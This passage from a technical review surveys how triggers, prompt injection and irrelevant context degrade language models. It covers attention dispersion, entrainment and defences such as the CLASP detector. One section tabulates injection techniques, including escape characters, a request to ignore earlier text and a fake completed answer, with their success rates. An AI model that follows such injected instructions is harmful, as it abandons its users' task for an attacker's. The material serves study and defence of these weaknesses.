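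One optimised trigger, which contained a special end-of-document token, did reduce Jamba's score to zero. It also reduced Mamba and Pythia to the level of guessing, but two instruction-tuned Llama models and SmolLM3 resisted it. Pythia has no recurrent state to poison, so Le Mercier and colleagues attribute this result to a failure that is not specific to state space models. A model of any architecture could ignore the abstract if it learned during training to treat text before the marker as unrelated.

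A decoding error may be a simpler explanation for the collapse. The faulty code deleted special tokens from the text before it cut off the prompt, so when a prompt contained one, the code could cut off the whole answer as well. An appendix attributes Mamba's score of zero for the special token alone to this error. If the error also affected the longer trigger, the collapse could be partly or entirely an artefact. The skill score cannot be used to check this, because it is zero both for a model that guesses and for one whose answers the code has cut off.

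Mamba-2 uses one retention factor for all the numbers in a head's state, so a single low value erases them together, but an attacker has to cause this in many heads at once. Four of the seven triggers lowered its score and three raised it. A search tailored to the model then tried 95 triggers, and 37 of them reduced the skill score to zero. Mamba-2 answered only about 56% of the questions correctly without a trigger, so this took only a small drop in accuracy. The most effective triggers lowered its accuracy to about 46%.

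### Triggers and prompt injection

Le Mercier and colleagues found stronger signs of a weakness in Jamba when they placed a trigger before a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model is processing. They tested three tasks: sentiment analysis, spam detection and recognising duplicate sentences. The table gives the average attack success value, which is higher when the model carries out the injected instruction more successfully.

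| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Request to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completed answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

With all three combined, success rose by 0.253 in Jamba and 0.107 in the smaller Llama, and fell by 0.107 in the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues call this clean evidence of a weakness specific to state space models, but the individual rows don't support that conclusion well. As they note, the larger Llama's score fell because the request to ignore earlier text made it less likely to follow the injection. The fake answer, which caused most of Mamba's losses in the retrieval test, raised success by about 46% in both Jamba and the larger Llama.

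The fake answer had a larger absolute effect on Jamba (0.223 against 0.126), and it slightly reduced success in the smaller Llama. But the three models differ in their training as well as their architecture, and the two transformers differ from each other about as much as they differ from Jamba. The test also can't show whether a model has forgotten its original task or remembers it and follows the new instruction anyway. Measuring whether Jamba could still recall the original task after the trigger would help distinguish these cases.

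### Detecting triggers with CLASP

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) presents a detector that screens documents before another language model reads them. A copy of Mamba processes the document, and the detector takes 409 measurements for each token from the outputs of 26 of Mamba's layers. These include the strength of 13 entries that tend to be more active at triggers, and summaries such as the mean and overall size of the output. A set of decision trees then classifies each token as harmful or harmless.

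The test corpus contained 2,483 résumés in three versions: unaltered, with one or two harmful triggers, and with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places. Without the harmless phrases, the detector could have learned to flag any sentence that looked out of place. The main results use the 200 most useful measurements and the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged résumés that contain a trigger with the share of affected résumés that the detector finds.

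| Triggers in the test | F1 score for whole résumés |
|---|---|
| Same triggers as in training | 99.3% |
| One trigger left out of training at a time | 96.9% |
| A group of similar triggers left out, first group | 94.3% |
| A group of similar triggers left out, second group | 98.3% |
| A group of similar triggers left out, third group | 82.2% |

These scores would be lower in practice because a third of the test résumés contained a trigger. For the third group, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of résumés without a trigger. If only 1 résumé in 100 contained a trigger, more than 90% of its warnings would be false. Even with familiar triggers, close to 30% of warnings would be false. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review for this reason, particularly because common features of honest résumés, such as semicolons and the word "I", often caused false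 alarms.

The CLASP paper says that its detector detects the signature of a corrupted memory and should therefore work on other kinds of document, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The paper's 15 harmful triggers include a close variant of the one that hardly affected Mamba once the decoding error was corrected, so the detector may partly recognise phrases typical of attacks, whether or not they erase anything from memory. The paper tests the detector only on résumés and doesn't try triggers designed to evade it.

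### Adversarial training on image sequences

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared state space models with and without attention on images, which the models read one pixel at a time. An attacker could change every pixel slightly, which is a different threat from inserting a few tokens. The comparison is still useful because the researchers trained all the models on the same data, with the same number of layers and the same hidden dimension.

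S4, DSS and S5 have fixed updates, Mamba's update depends on the input, and Mega combines a fixed update with attention. Without adversarial training, none of these models exceeded 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Qi and colleagues then trained them on attacked images in several ways, including plain adversarial training and TRADES, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

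| Model | CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | MNIST, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 89.0% |
| DSS | 31.7% | 32.6% | 89.5% |
| S5 | 28.9% | 26.6% | 81.2% |
| Mamba | 33.1% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Mega (with attention) | 25.8% | 37.5% | 11.1% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Mega had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (72.5% after plain adversarial training, against 58.7% for Mamba) and was the most robust there under a weaker ten-step attack. But under AutoAttack, it ranked first in one column and last in the other two. It also overfitted to the attacks it saw in training. Its accuracy on test images under the ten-step attack peaked at 40.5%, then fell to 30.7% as plain adversarial training continued.

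They also argue that Mamba's errors can grow without limit as the step size approaches zero, because the formula for the write factor divides by the step size. This seems to be a mistake. The numerator shrinks at the same rate as the step size, and the formula also multiplies by the step size, so the write factor approaches zero and the layer ignores the input, as Gu and Dao intended. The paper's measurements are still a concern, though. After TRADES training, Mamba's state space component increased the difference between the internal features of clean and attacked images more than 40-fold, far more than in the models with fixed updates.

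Attention reduced such differences, but a much simpler component achieved nearly the same robustness. Qi and colleagues added a small learned function that rescales and shifts the state space layer's output at each position. After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, DSS with this function reached 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 69.4% on clean images, compared with 37.5% and 71.0% for Mega, which uses attention. At least in this setting, a recurrent model gained most of the benefit of attention without comparing tokens with each other.

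## Why attention weakens as irrelevant tokens accumulate

The attention weights in a head sum to one, so each irrelevant token takes a little weight from the relevant ones, though it can't erase the keys and values that the transformer has stored. As the text gets longer, every token's weight shrinks towards zero, which is called dispersion.

### The dispersion lemma

Veličković and colleagues proved that dispersion is unavoidable if the attention scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose every score in a head lies between m and M, and write δ = M − m for the score spread. The numerator of a token's weight is then at most exp(M), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m). Therefore

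wᵢ ≤ exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(δ)/n

No weight is below exp(−δ)/n, by the same argument with the limits swapped. If the scores are divided by a temperature θ before the softmax, δ/θ replaces δ, with θ = 1 in ordinary attention.

Attention scores stay within fixed limits because a language model has a finite vocabulary, so one of its token embeddings must be the longest. The feed-forward networks are continuous functions, which turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs. An attention head averages value vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. The limits on queries, keys and scores in every layer therefore depend on the model's weights but not on the length of the text.

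*SEMA* (Tran, Xue et al., 2026) extends the proof to attention that replaces the exponential with any other positive continuous function. It also shows that the result can fail without the bound on the scores. If the score of the jth token is log(1/j²), the first token keeps more than 60% of the weight however many tokens follow. ALiBi, a position-encoding method, has a similar effect because it lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance. Nearby tokens then keep their weight, but a relevant token far back loses almost all of its weight.

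The lemma also implies that a single adversarial token in a very long text can't receive much weight in a head whose attention scores have a small spread. Irrelevant tokens cause harm collectively, because thousands of tiny weights can add up to nearly all of the attention.

### How much weight a relevant token can keep

The best case for one relevant token is to have the highest score while all the others have the lowest. Its weight is then

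w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−δ))

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two small language models from Google, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In Gemma 7B it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74 and averaged 5.82. The table applies the formula to the lowest, average and highest spreads in Gemma 2B.

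| Tokens | Spread 2.28 | Spread 5.69 | Spread 14.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 75% | above 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 0.24% | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| 128,000 | 0.008% | 0.23% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 72% |

A real head would usually give the relevant token less attention than this, because some irrelevant tokens would score above the minimum. The result is also very sensitive to the spread. At one standard deviation (2.05) above the average, the relevant token's share of attention at 4,000 tokens rises from 6.9% to 36%.

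Solving the formula for the score gap g that a relevant token needs to hold a given weight w gives

g = log(n − 1) + log(w / (1 − w))

When a token receives half the attention weight, the last term is zero and the gap is log(n − 1). This gap is 8.3 at 4,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million, growing by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length.

By the lemma, the attention weight on a relevant token eventually falls below any threshold, but the length at which this matters varies between heads. A relevant token could hold half the weight up to about 300 tokens in a head with Gemma 2B's average spread, and up to about 2.6 million in the head with the largest spread. The lemma also assumes the model's weights are fixed, but training on longer texts might teach some heads a wider spread. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why training keeps spreads moderate. Errors in the training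 data discourage very large weights, and once attention is already sharp, little gradient remains to lower irrelevant scores.

A low attention weight doesn't necessarily cause an error. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and those of the irrelevant tokens point in random directions, so that they largely cancel out. At 4,000 tokens and a spread of 5.69, the irrelevant tokens together contribute a vector of length about 0.015, while the relevant token contributes one of length 0.069. Later layers could still pick out the relevant token's contribution, which is almost five times as large. If the irrelevant tokens' value vectors are similar, however, they don't cancel out, and their combined contribution can approach a length of 0.93.

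We therefore need experiments to tell whether dispersion causes errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The head put nearly all its weight on the largest item in sets of the training size, but the weight spread to other items in bigger sets.

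Dispersion may not explain the whole decline. The items came from the same range of values at every set size, so in a larger set the second-largest value is closer to the largest. A head that ranks items slightly inaccurately will therefore score the wrong item highest more often.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested dispersion at a much larger scale in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a whole collection of documents and generate the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

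The model lets each document's tokens attend only to their own document, while the question attends to all the documents. It restarts its position count at every document and always places the question at position 300. Adding documents therefore increases the number of tokens competing for the question's attention without increasing any positional distances.

For comparison, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a dense retriever from the same base model. The retriever turns the question and each document into separate vectors and picks the closest match, so it has no softmax over the collection. The table shows how often each system's first choice was correct on two sets of 400 questions. The last column covers layer 19, where BlockSearch largely settles on the first digit of its answer. It shows how much of that layer's output came from the correct document, as a ratio of vector lengths.

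| Documents | MS MARCO: BlockSearch | MS MARCO: dense retriever | HotpotQA: BlockSearch | HotpotQA: dense retriever | Correct document's share (MS MARCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 97.5% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 64.2% | 92.2% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 13.0% | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.01 |

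Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion. The total output of layer 19 shrank by only 36%, so the contribution of the wrong documents replaced that of the correct one. The wrong documents' value vectors evidently did not cancel out as random vectors would.

Part of the decline on MS MARCO comes from similar but wrong documents rather than from dispersion. The full collection contains 24 such documents for each question, and the smaller collections are random samples of it. A collection of 500 includes on average less than one of a given question's 24, while a collection of 10,000 includes all of them. That explains why the dense retriever also lost most of its accuracy. Gemini-3-flash, which the paper cites as evidence that the collapse is general, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, about as much as the dense retriever did. HotpotQA is better evidence for dispersion because the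 dense retriever kept most of its accuracy there, while BlockSearch lost nearly all of its own.

The attention scores also got worse. With 500 documents, at least one of layer 19's 16 heads ranked the correct document first for 98% of the MS MARCO questions. With 10,000 documents, this was true for only 8%. A results table in the paper contradicts this analysis, giving 100% for the same measure. Sharper attention alone can't recover a document that no head ranks first.

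In a more direct test of the diagnosis, BlockSearch ranked the documents by their attention scores in layer 16, and only the top 256 took part in attention from layer 17 onwards. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA and from 0.2% to 18.8% on MS MARCO, close to the dense retriever on both. Much of the information needed to find the correct document was therefore still available, but the model failed to use it while thousands of other documents competed for attention.

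### Losses from length without competing tokens

Dispersion cannot be the only reason models do worse on long inputs. Du, Tian and colleagues found large drops in performance even when the irrelevant tokens received no attention (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025).

In one experiment, researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 filler tokens between the two. To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers had them repeat the evidence and question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, yet its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than without filler.

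That filler consisted of essays, which might distract a model. Whitespace carries almost no information, but it still lowered Llama's accuracy by 48% on a task that asks for the sum of three variables. Du and colleagues then masked the filler, which sets its attention weights to zero. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
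| Sum of three variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

With the filler masked, softmax covers the same tokens as in the short input, so dispersion can't contribute. The masked tokens still occupy positions, however, so the evidence now lies 30,000 positions before the question. Both models rotate queries and keys according to position, which makes each attention score depend on the distance between the two tokens. Their training probably included relatively few examples of such long distances.

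Du and colleagues also kept the distance constant by putting the evidence right next to the question and the whitespace in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They conclude that length itself hurts performance, regardless of distance or distraction. But they did not mask the whitespace in this test, so it again took a share of the attention. Each test removes one possible cause and leaves the other, so distance and dispersion together could explain both results. BlockSearch complements the masking test because it adds competing tokens while keeping distances fixed.

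Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o fell by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. A Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have refused to answer or used the wrong format. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

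Du and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require changing the model: prompting it to copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. This removes both the distance and the competing tokens. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, it raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. However, any evidence the model fails to copy is lost.

### Sharpening the softmax

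Lowering the temperature widens the effective spread. A temperature of 0.5 doubles Gemma 2B's average spread from 5.69 to 11.38, which raises the maximum attention weight of one relevant token among 4,000 from 7% to 96%.

Veličković and colleagues propose an adaptive softmax temperature, which is lowered when a head's weights are too evenly spread. Without retraining, it helped only slightly in the maximum-finding task. The largest gain was at 1,024 items, where accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7%. At 16,384 items, it rose from 12.4% to 14.0%. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks, the model with the modified softmax beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them. They describe the method as ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

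Sharpening gives more weight to the highest-scoring token, whether or not it is the right one. If the token the model needs ranks second, a lower temperature reduces its weight. Veličković and colleagues therefore advise against setting a trained model's temperature to zero, which would give all the weight to the top token.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s·log n, where s is a learned number for each head. Since the gap a relevant token needs grows as log n, this makes the actual gap grow at the same rate. If the top token leads all the others by g, its weight is approximately

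w ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·g))

As n grows, the weight approaches 1 if the lead g is above 1/s and 0 if it is below. With s = 0.43, this threshold is about 2.3 at any length. The scaled scores have no fixed upper limit, so the dispersion lemma doesn't apply.

Nakanishi trained a small transformer with a separate learnable multiplier for each context length and found that the learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived the same rate from a simplified model. Slower growth makes all token vectors collapse to a single direction, while faster growth makes each token attend only to itself. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that at the logarithmic rate, attention concentrates on a roughly constant number of tokens, and the content still determines which ones.

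Nakanishi's models, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, predicted text better than an ordinary transformer at up to about ten times that length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also reports that the scaling helped almost every position encoding tested work on longer texts. Gollapudi and colleagues tried it in BlockSearch, along with the shortlist of 256 documents and a learned sink. The table gives accuracy on the largest collections, which had 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and 8,607 for Natural Questions. The text of their paper gives slightly different figures for a few cells.

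| Version | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With learned sink | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| With log n scaling | 30.3% | 16.5% | 56.8% |
| With shortlist | 34.6% | 18.8% | 78.5% |
| With scaling and shortlist | 34.3% | 20.5% | 72.5% |
| Dense retriever | 39.6% | 20.2% | 79.5% |

Log n scaling recovered much of the lost accuracy, even though the correct document's share of layer 19's attention on MS MARCO rose from 0.18% to only 1.9%. This supports the earlier point that a small weight can be enough. Scaling worked much less well on LIMIT, a benchmark unlike the training data. In a collection of 10,000 documents, the model with scaling alone found a correct document for only 1.3% of questions, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever and 13.5% for the model with both scaling and the shortlist.

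The drawback of log n scaling is that a close second gets less weight relative to the leader as the text grows. In ordinary softmax, a token that scores 1 below the leader always gets 37% of the leader's weight. With log n scaling and s = 0.43, it gets 2.8% at 4,000 tokens and 0.26% at a million. An adversarial token with a large enough lead would also take nearly all the weight in a text of any length, whereas in ordinary softmax dispersion would eventually dilute it.

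### Sinks and differential attention

A learned sink adds a constant, exp(b), to the softmax denominator. It works like an extra token with no value vector, so when no token is relevant to a head, most of the head's attention can go to the sink and its output will be small. But the sink reduces every token's weight by the same factor, so the relevant token gains nothing relative to the irrelevant ones, which fits the tiny improvements in the table. The sink may also suppress the output of a head with weak evidence along with the noise. On LIMIT's smallest collection, of 46 documents, the sink lowered accuracy from 35.4% to 25.2%.

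Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other, so that noise common to both cancels. Tran and colleagues point out that both sets shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their difference does too. The subtraction can still be useful because it can change the balance between tokens. For example, if the first set gives a relevant token 6.9% of the weight among 4,000 tokens and the second spreads its weight evenly, subtracting leaves the relevant token with about 6.9% but changes the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens from 93% to −6.9%. If both sets gave the relevant token a high weight, however, the subtraction would remove most of it. Neither Tran and colleagues nor Veličković and colleagues measured how much differential attention improves accuracy.

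### Giving irrelevant tokens a weight of zero

Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them has no effect on the output. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, do this by replacing softmax with a function called α-entmax:

wᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here α is above 1, and τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. Since no weight can exceed 1, any token that scores at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest-scoring token gets zero weight. For α = 1.5, the value they used, this gap is 2 regardless of the text's length.

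In "great film Tuesday", the scores were 3, 1 and 0. With α = 1.5, "great" gets all the weight and the output is exactly 1, however many more tokens like "Tuesday" follow. But if an attacker replaces "Tuesday" with the token that scores 4, that token gets 83% of the weight and "great" gets 17%. The output is then −0.66, which is worse than the −0.45 under softmax. With a score of 5, the attacker's token would take all the weight. A zero weight also passes no gradient back to the score, which makes the mistake harder to correct in training.

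A fixed α can also discard too much. In longer texts, chance produces higher top scores, and useful tokens may then fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a scaling factor that depends on length and content, and can rise or fall as the text grows. They compared this adaptive version with the alternatives, including top-k attention, which keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens (here 32). The table shows accuracy on texts longer than those in training.

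| Task | Length relative to training | Softmax | Log n scaling | Top-k | α-entmax | Adaptive α-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the value that goes with a key | 1,024 times | 3.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reversing a sequence | 4 times | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Finding one stated fact in filler text | 8 times | 0.8% | 75.2% | not tested | 1.2% | 97.4% |

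The adaptive version did best on these tasks, but not on every task. When copying sequences 64 times the training length, it reached 86.6%, barely above softmax (85.5%) and below log n scaling (95.8%). No method could sort sequences eight times the training length. These were small models. The largest, used for the fact-finding task, had 420 million parameters. *TabICLv2* (2026) notes that replacements for softmax need special software because they don't work with the fast implementations that most models use.

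Top-k attention loses information whenever more than k tokens matter. In the recall task, its accuracy fell from 99.9% at twice the training length to 6.2% at four times. The model can still select a token it left out, in another head or layer or for another query, if it keeps the token's key and value in memory, whereas a recurrent model cannot recover information it has overwritten.

Hierarchical sparse attention reduces computation by selecting blocks of tokens rather than single tokens. The model computes a summary of each block, compares the query with the summaries, and applies softmax only to the tokens in the blocks it selects. If the summary doesn't reflect the one important token in a block, the model misses that token, however well its key would have matched the query.

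Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, compared three such methods with full attention. NSA and InfLLMv2 select a fixed number of blocks, while DashAttention uses α-entmax to select a number that varies with the query. All three skipped about 75% of the blocks. They adapted the same 8-billion-parameter model to each method and trained it on 16,000-token texts. The table gives results at that length on two long-text benchmarks, RULER and HELMET, and lists one of RULER's hardest retrieval tests separately.

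| Method | RULER average | Hard retrieval test | HELMET average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 85.3% | 96% | 47.7% |
| NSA | 55.0% | 12% | 35.8% |
| InfLLMv2 | 78.9% | 52% | 45.9% |
| DashAttention | 83.6% | 86% | 46.9% |

Full attention had the highest average on both benchmarks. Skipping tokens the model needed evidently did more harm than dispersion at a length the model had trained on. The drop from full attention was largest in retrieval, where missing one block can make the answer impossible to find. Huang and colleagues also show that dispersion can return in methods such as NSA and InfLLMv2, because these methods average softmax weights over several heads before choosing blocks.

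Skipping more blocks widened the differences. With about 90% of blocks skipped, DashAttention's HELMET average fell to 39.4%, still 9 points above InfLLMv2 and 19 above NSA. The best RULER score, 86.7%, came from training the model with DashAttention and then running it with full attention. Sparse training may have taught the model to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more clearly, while full attention at test time kept it from skipping any tokens.

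## How irrelevant text reaches the answer inside a language model

Dispersion weakens a single attention head, but a language model has hundreds of heads across dozens of layers, and irrelevant text can affect the answer through many of those heads. In the prompt "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", the first sentence is unrelated to Germany and suggests no other answer, yet it can lower the model's score for "Berlin".

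### How added text changes the score for "Berlin"

Each position has a vector, called its residual stream, to which every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output. To predict the next word, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position (here, "is") with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

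Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, distinguish five types of added text and give an example of how each changes the logit of "Berlin".

| Type | Text before the question | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Contradictory | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
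| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The longer irrelevant sentence lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false one did. A change of −2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth of their previous value, relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. But if the logits of the other plausible answers fall just as much, the probabilities hardly change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

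Averages over many factual questions suggest that this often happens. The table shows how irrelevant text changed the correct answer's logit and its lead over the strongest competitor. The short texts were single statements, and the long ones were Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Short text: logit | Short text: lead | Long text: logit | Long text: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
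| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama and Mistral, a short statement lowered the strongest competitor's logit nearly as much as the correct answer's, and in Qwen the statement helped the correct answer. The long paragraphs reduced the correct answer's lead in all five models. Helpful text raised the correct logit by only 0.5 to 1.0 on average, so the effect in the Berlin example is unusually large.

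### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text can also raise the scores of wrong answers. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models raise the probability of any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a single random word. They named this effect contextual entrainment. They put a sentence or a word before simple factual questions and tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The tokens from the added text typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1% and became 10 to 100 times as likely. Many would still be far less likely than the correct answer after such an increase.

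In induction, a better-known form of copying, a model given "A B" and later "A" again predicts "B". Entrainment does not require the repeated "A", but it does depend on meaning. Before a question about Greece, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" promoted "Asia". Related text could also help with the answer. Llama continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but adding a sentence about Russia's main language beforehand shifted its prediction towards "Spanish".

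*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in ten language models tested on Dutch stories. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but no green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" makes no sense because she ate no apple earlier, but the models gave "apple" a higher probability than in a version that mentioned only pears. Mentioning the word made it more likely even though the mention was negated. Human readers also read such passages faster when the story has mentioned the word.

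To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They adjusted the switches by gradient descent to widen the gap between the correct and the distracting logit while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads.

| Condition | Correct logit | Distracting logit | Gap | Average rank of distracting token |
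|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| Added text | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| No added text, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| Added text, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

Turning off the heads removed nearly all of the distracting token's gain. But the gap ended up larger than it had been without any added text, and it also grew when there was no distractor to suppress. The search selects for any head whose removal widens the gap, so some of the 36 may do something other than copy from the prompt. Entrainment made the wrong capital a much stronger candidate but didn't cause wrong answers in this test, where the correct answer ranked first on average in all four conditions.

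### Whether the same heads serve every question

The search selected a different set of heads for each of 15 relations, ranging from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for a product's manufacturer. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the relation. If so, a defence would need a separate set of heads for each kind of question.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute this. They ran a similar search on 19 relations, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Each time, they turned off the 80 top-ranked heads and measured how much of the lead that the correct answer had lost to the distractor came back. Turning off heads found on one relation recovered 140% of the loss on that relation, 96% on others in the same broad family and 84% on relations from different families.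 Turning off a set found by searching all the relations together recovered 146%.

Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads in this general set appeared in at least one of the relation-specific sets. This is weak evidence, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together be expected to contain about 63 of them. The average overlap is more convincing, since a relation-specific set shared 33 heads on average with the general set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The search therefore seems to find a group of heads shared across relations, plus some that matter more for particular relations. Zheng and Shi found much the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

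Turning off the general set also did less harm than turning off the relation-specific sets. On questions without a distractor, the correct answer was among Llama's top three predictions 82.9% of the time with all heads on and 84.1% with the general set off. Turning off a relation-specific set lowered this to 78.5% on average, and to 72.3% for the set found on capital cities. Niu and colleagues had reported only small side effects for their own capital-city set, but it had less than half as many heads.

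A recovery above 100% means that turning heads off does more than cancel the distractor. Activation patching is a gentler test that replaces some of the model's internal values on one prompt with those from another. Zheng and Shi replaced the outputs of the general set of heads at the final position with those from a run without the distractor, which recovered 60.4% of the lost lead. The heads carry much of the distractor's effect, but switching them off overstates how much.

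In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when that sentence has already appeared in the prompt. For six models, they searched for attention heads separately on each of 16 relations and called a head shared if at least half of the searches selected it. Shared heads made up 2% to 4% of all heads. The table gives averages over the six models when the added sentence is a true statement about a different subject.

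| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Disabling shared heads roughly halved entrainment, while disabling relation-specific sets nearly eliminated it, which again suggests a mixture of the two. But even with entrainment almost gone, the added sentence still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, about half of the original 16.8. The base version of Gemma-2-9B accounts for over half of the original loss because its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8%. Across the other models, disabling the relation-specific heads reduced the loss from 9.5 points to about 4. With or without Gemma-2-9B, copying from the prompt seems to explain only part of the harm.

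The evidence on model size is mixed. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured single tokens in older models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the boost to a token from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and also found that larger models repeated true statements less, but entrainment for false statements rose slightly with size. The studies used different models and measures, and it's unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Neither study suggests that increasing model size alone will eliminate entrainment.

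### Following the irrelevant sentence through the layers

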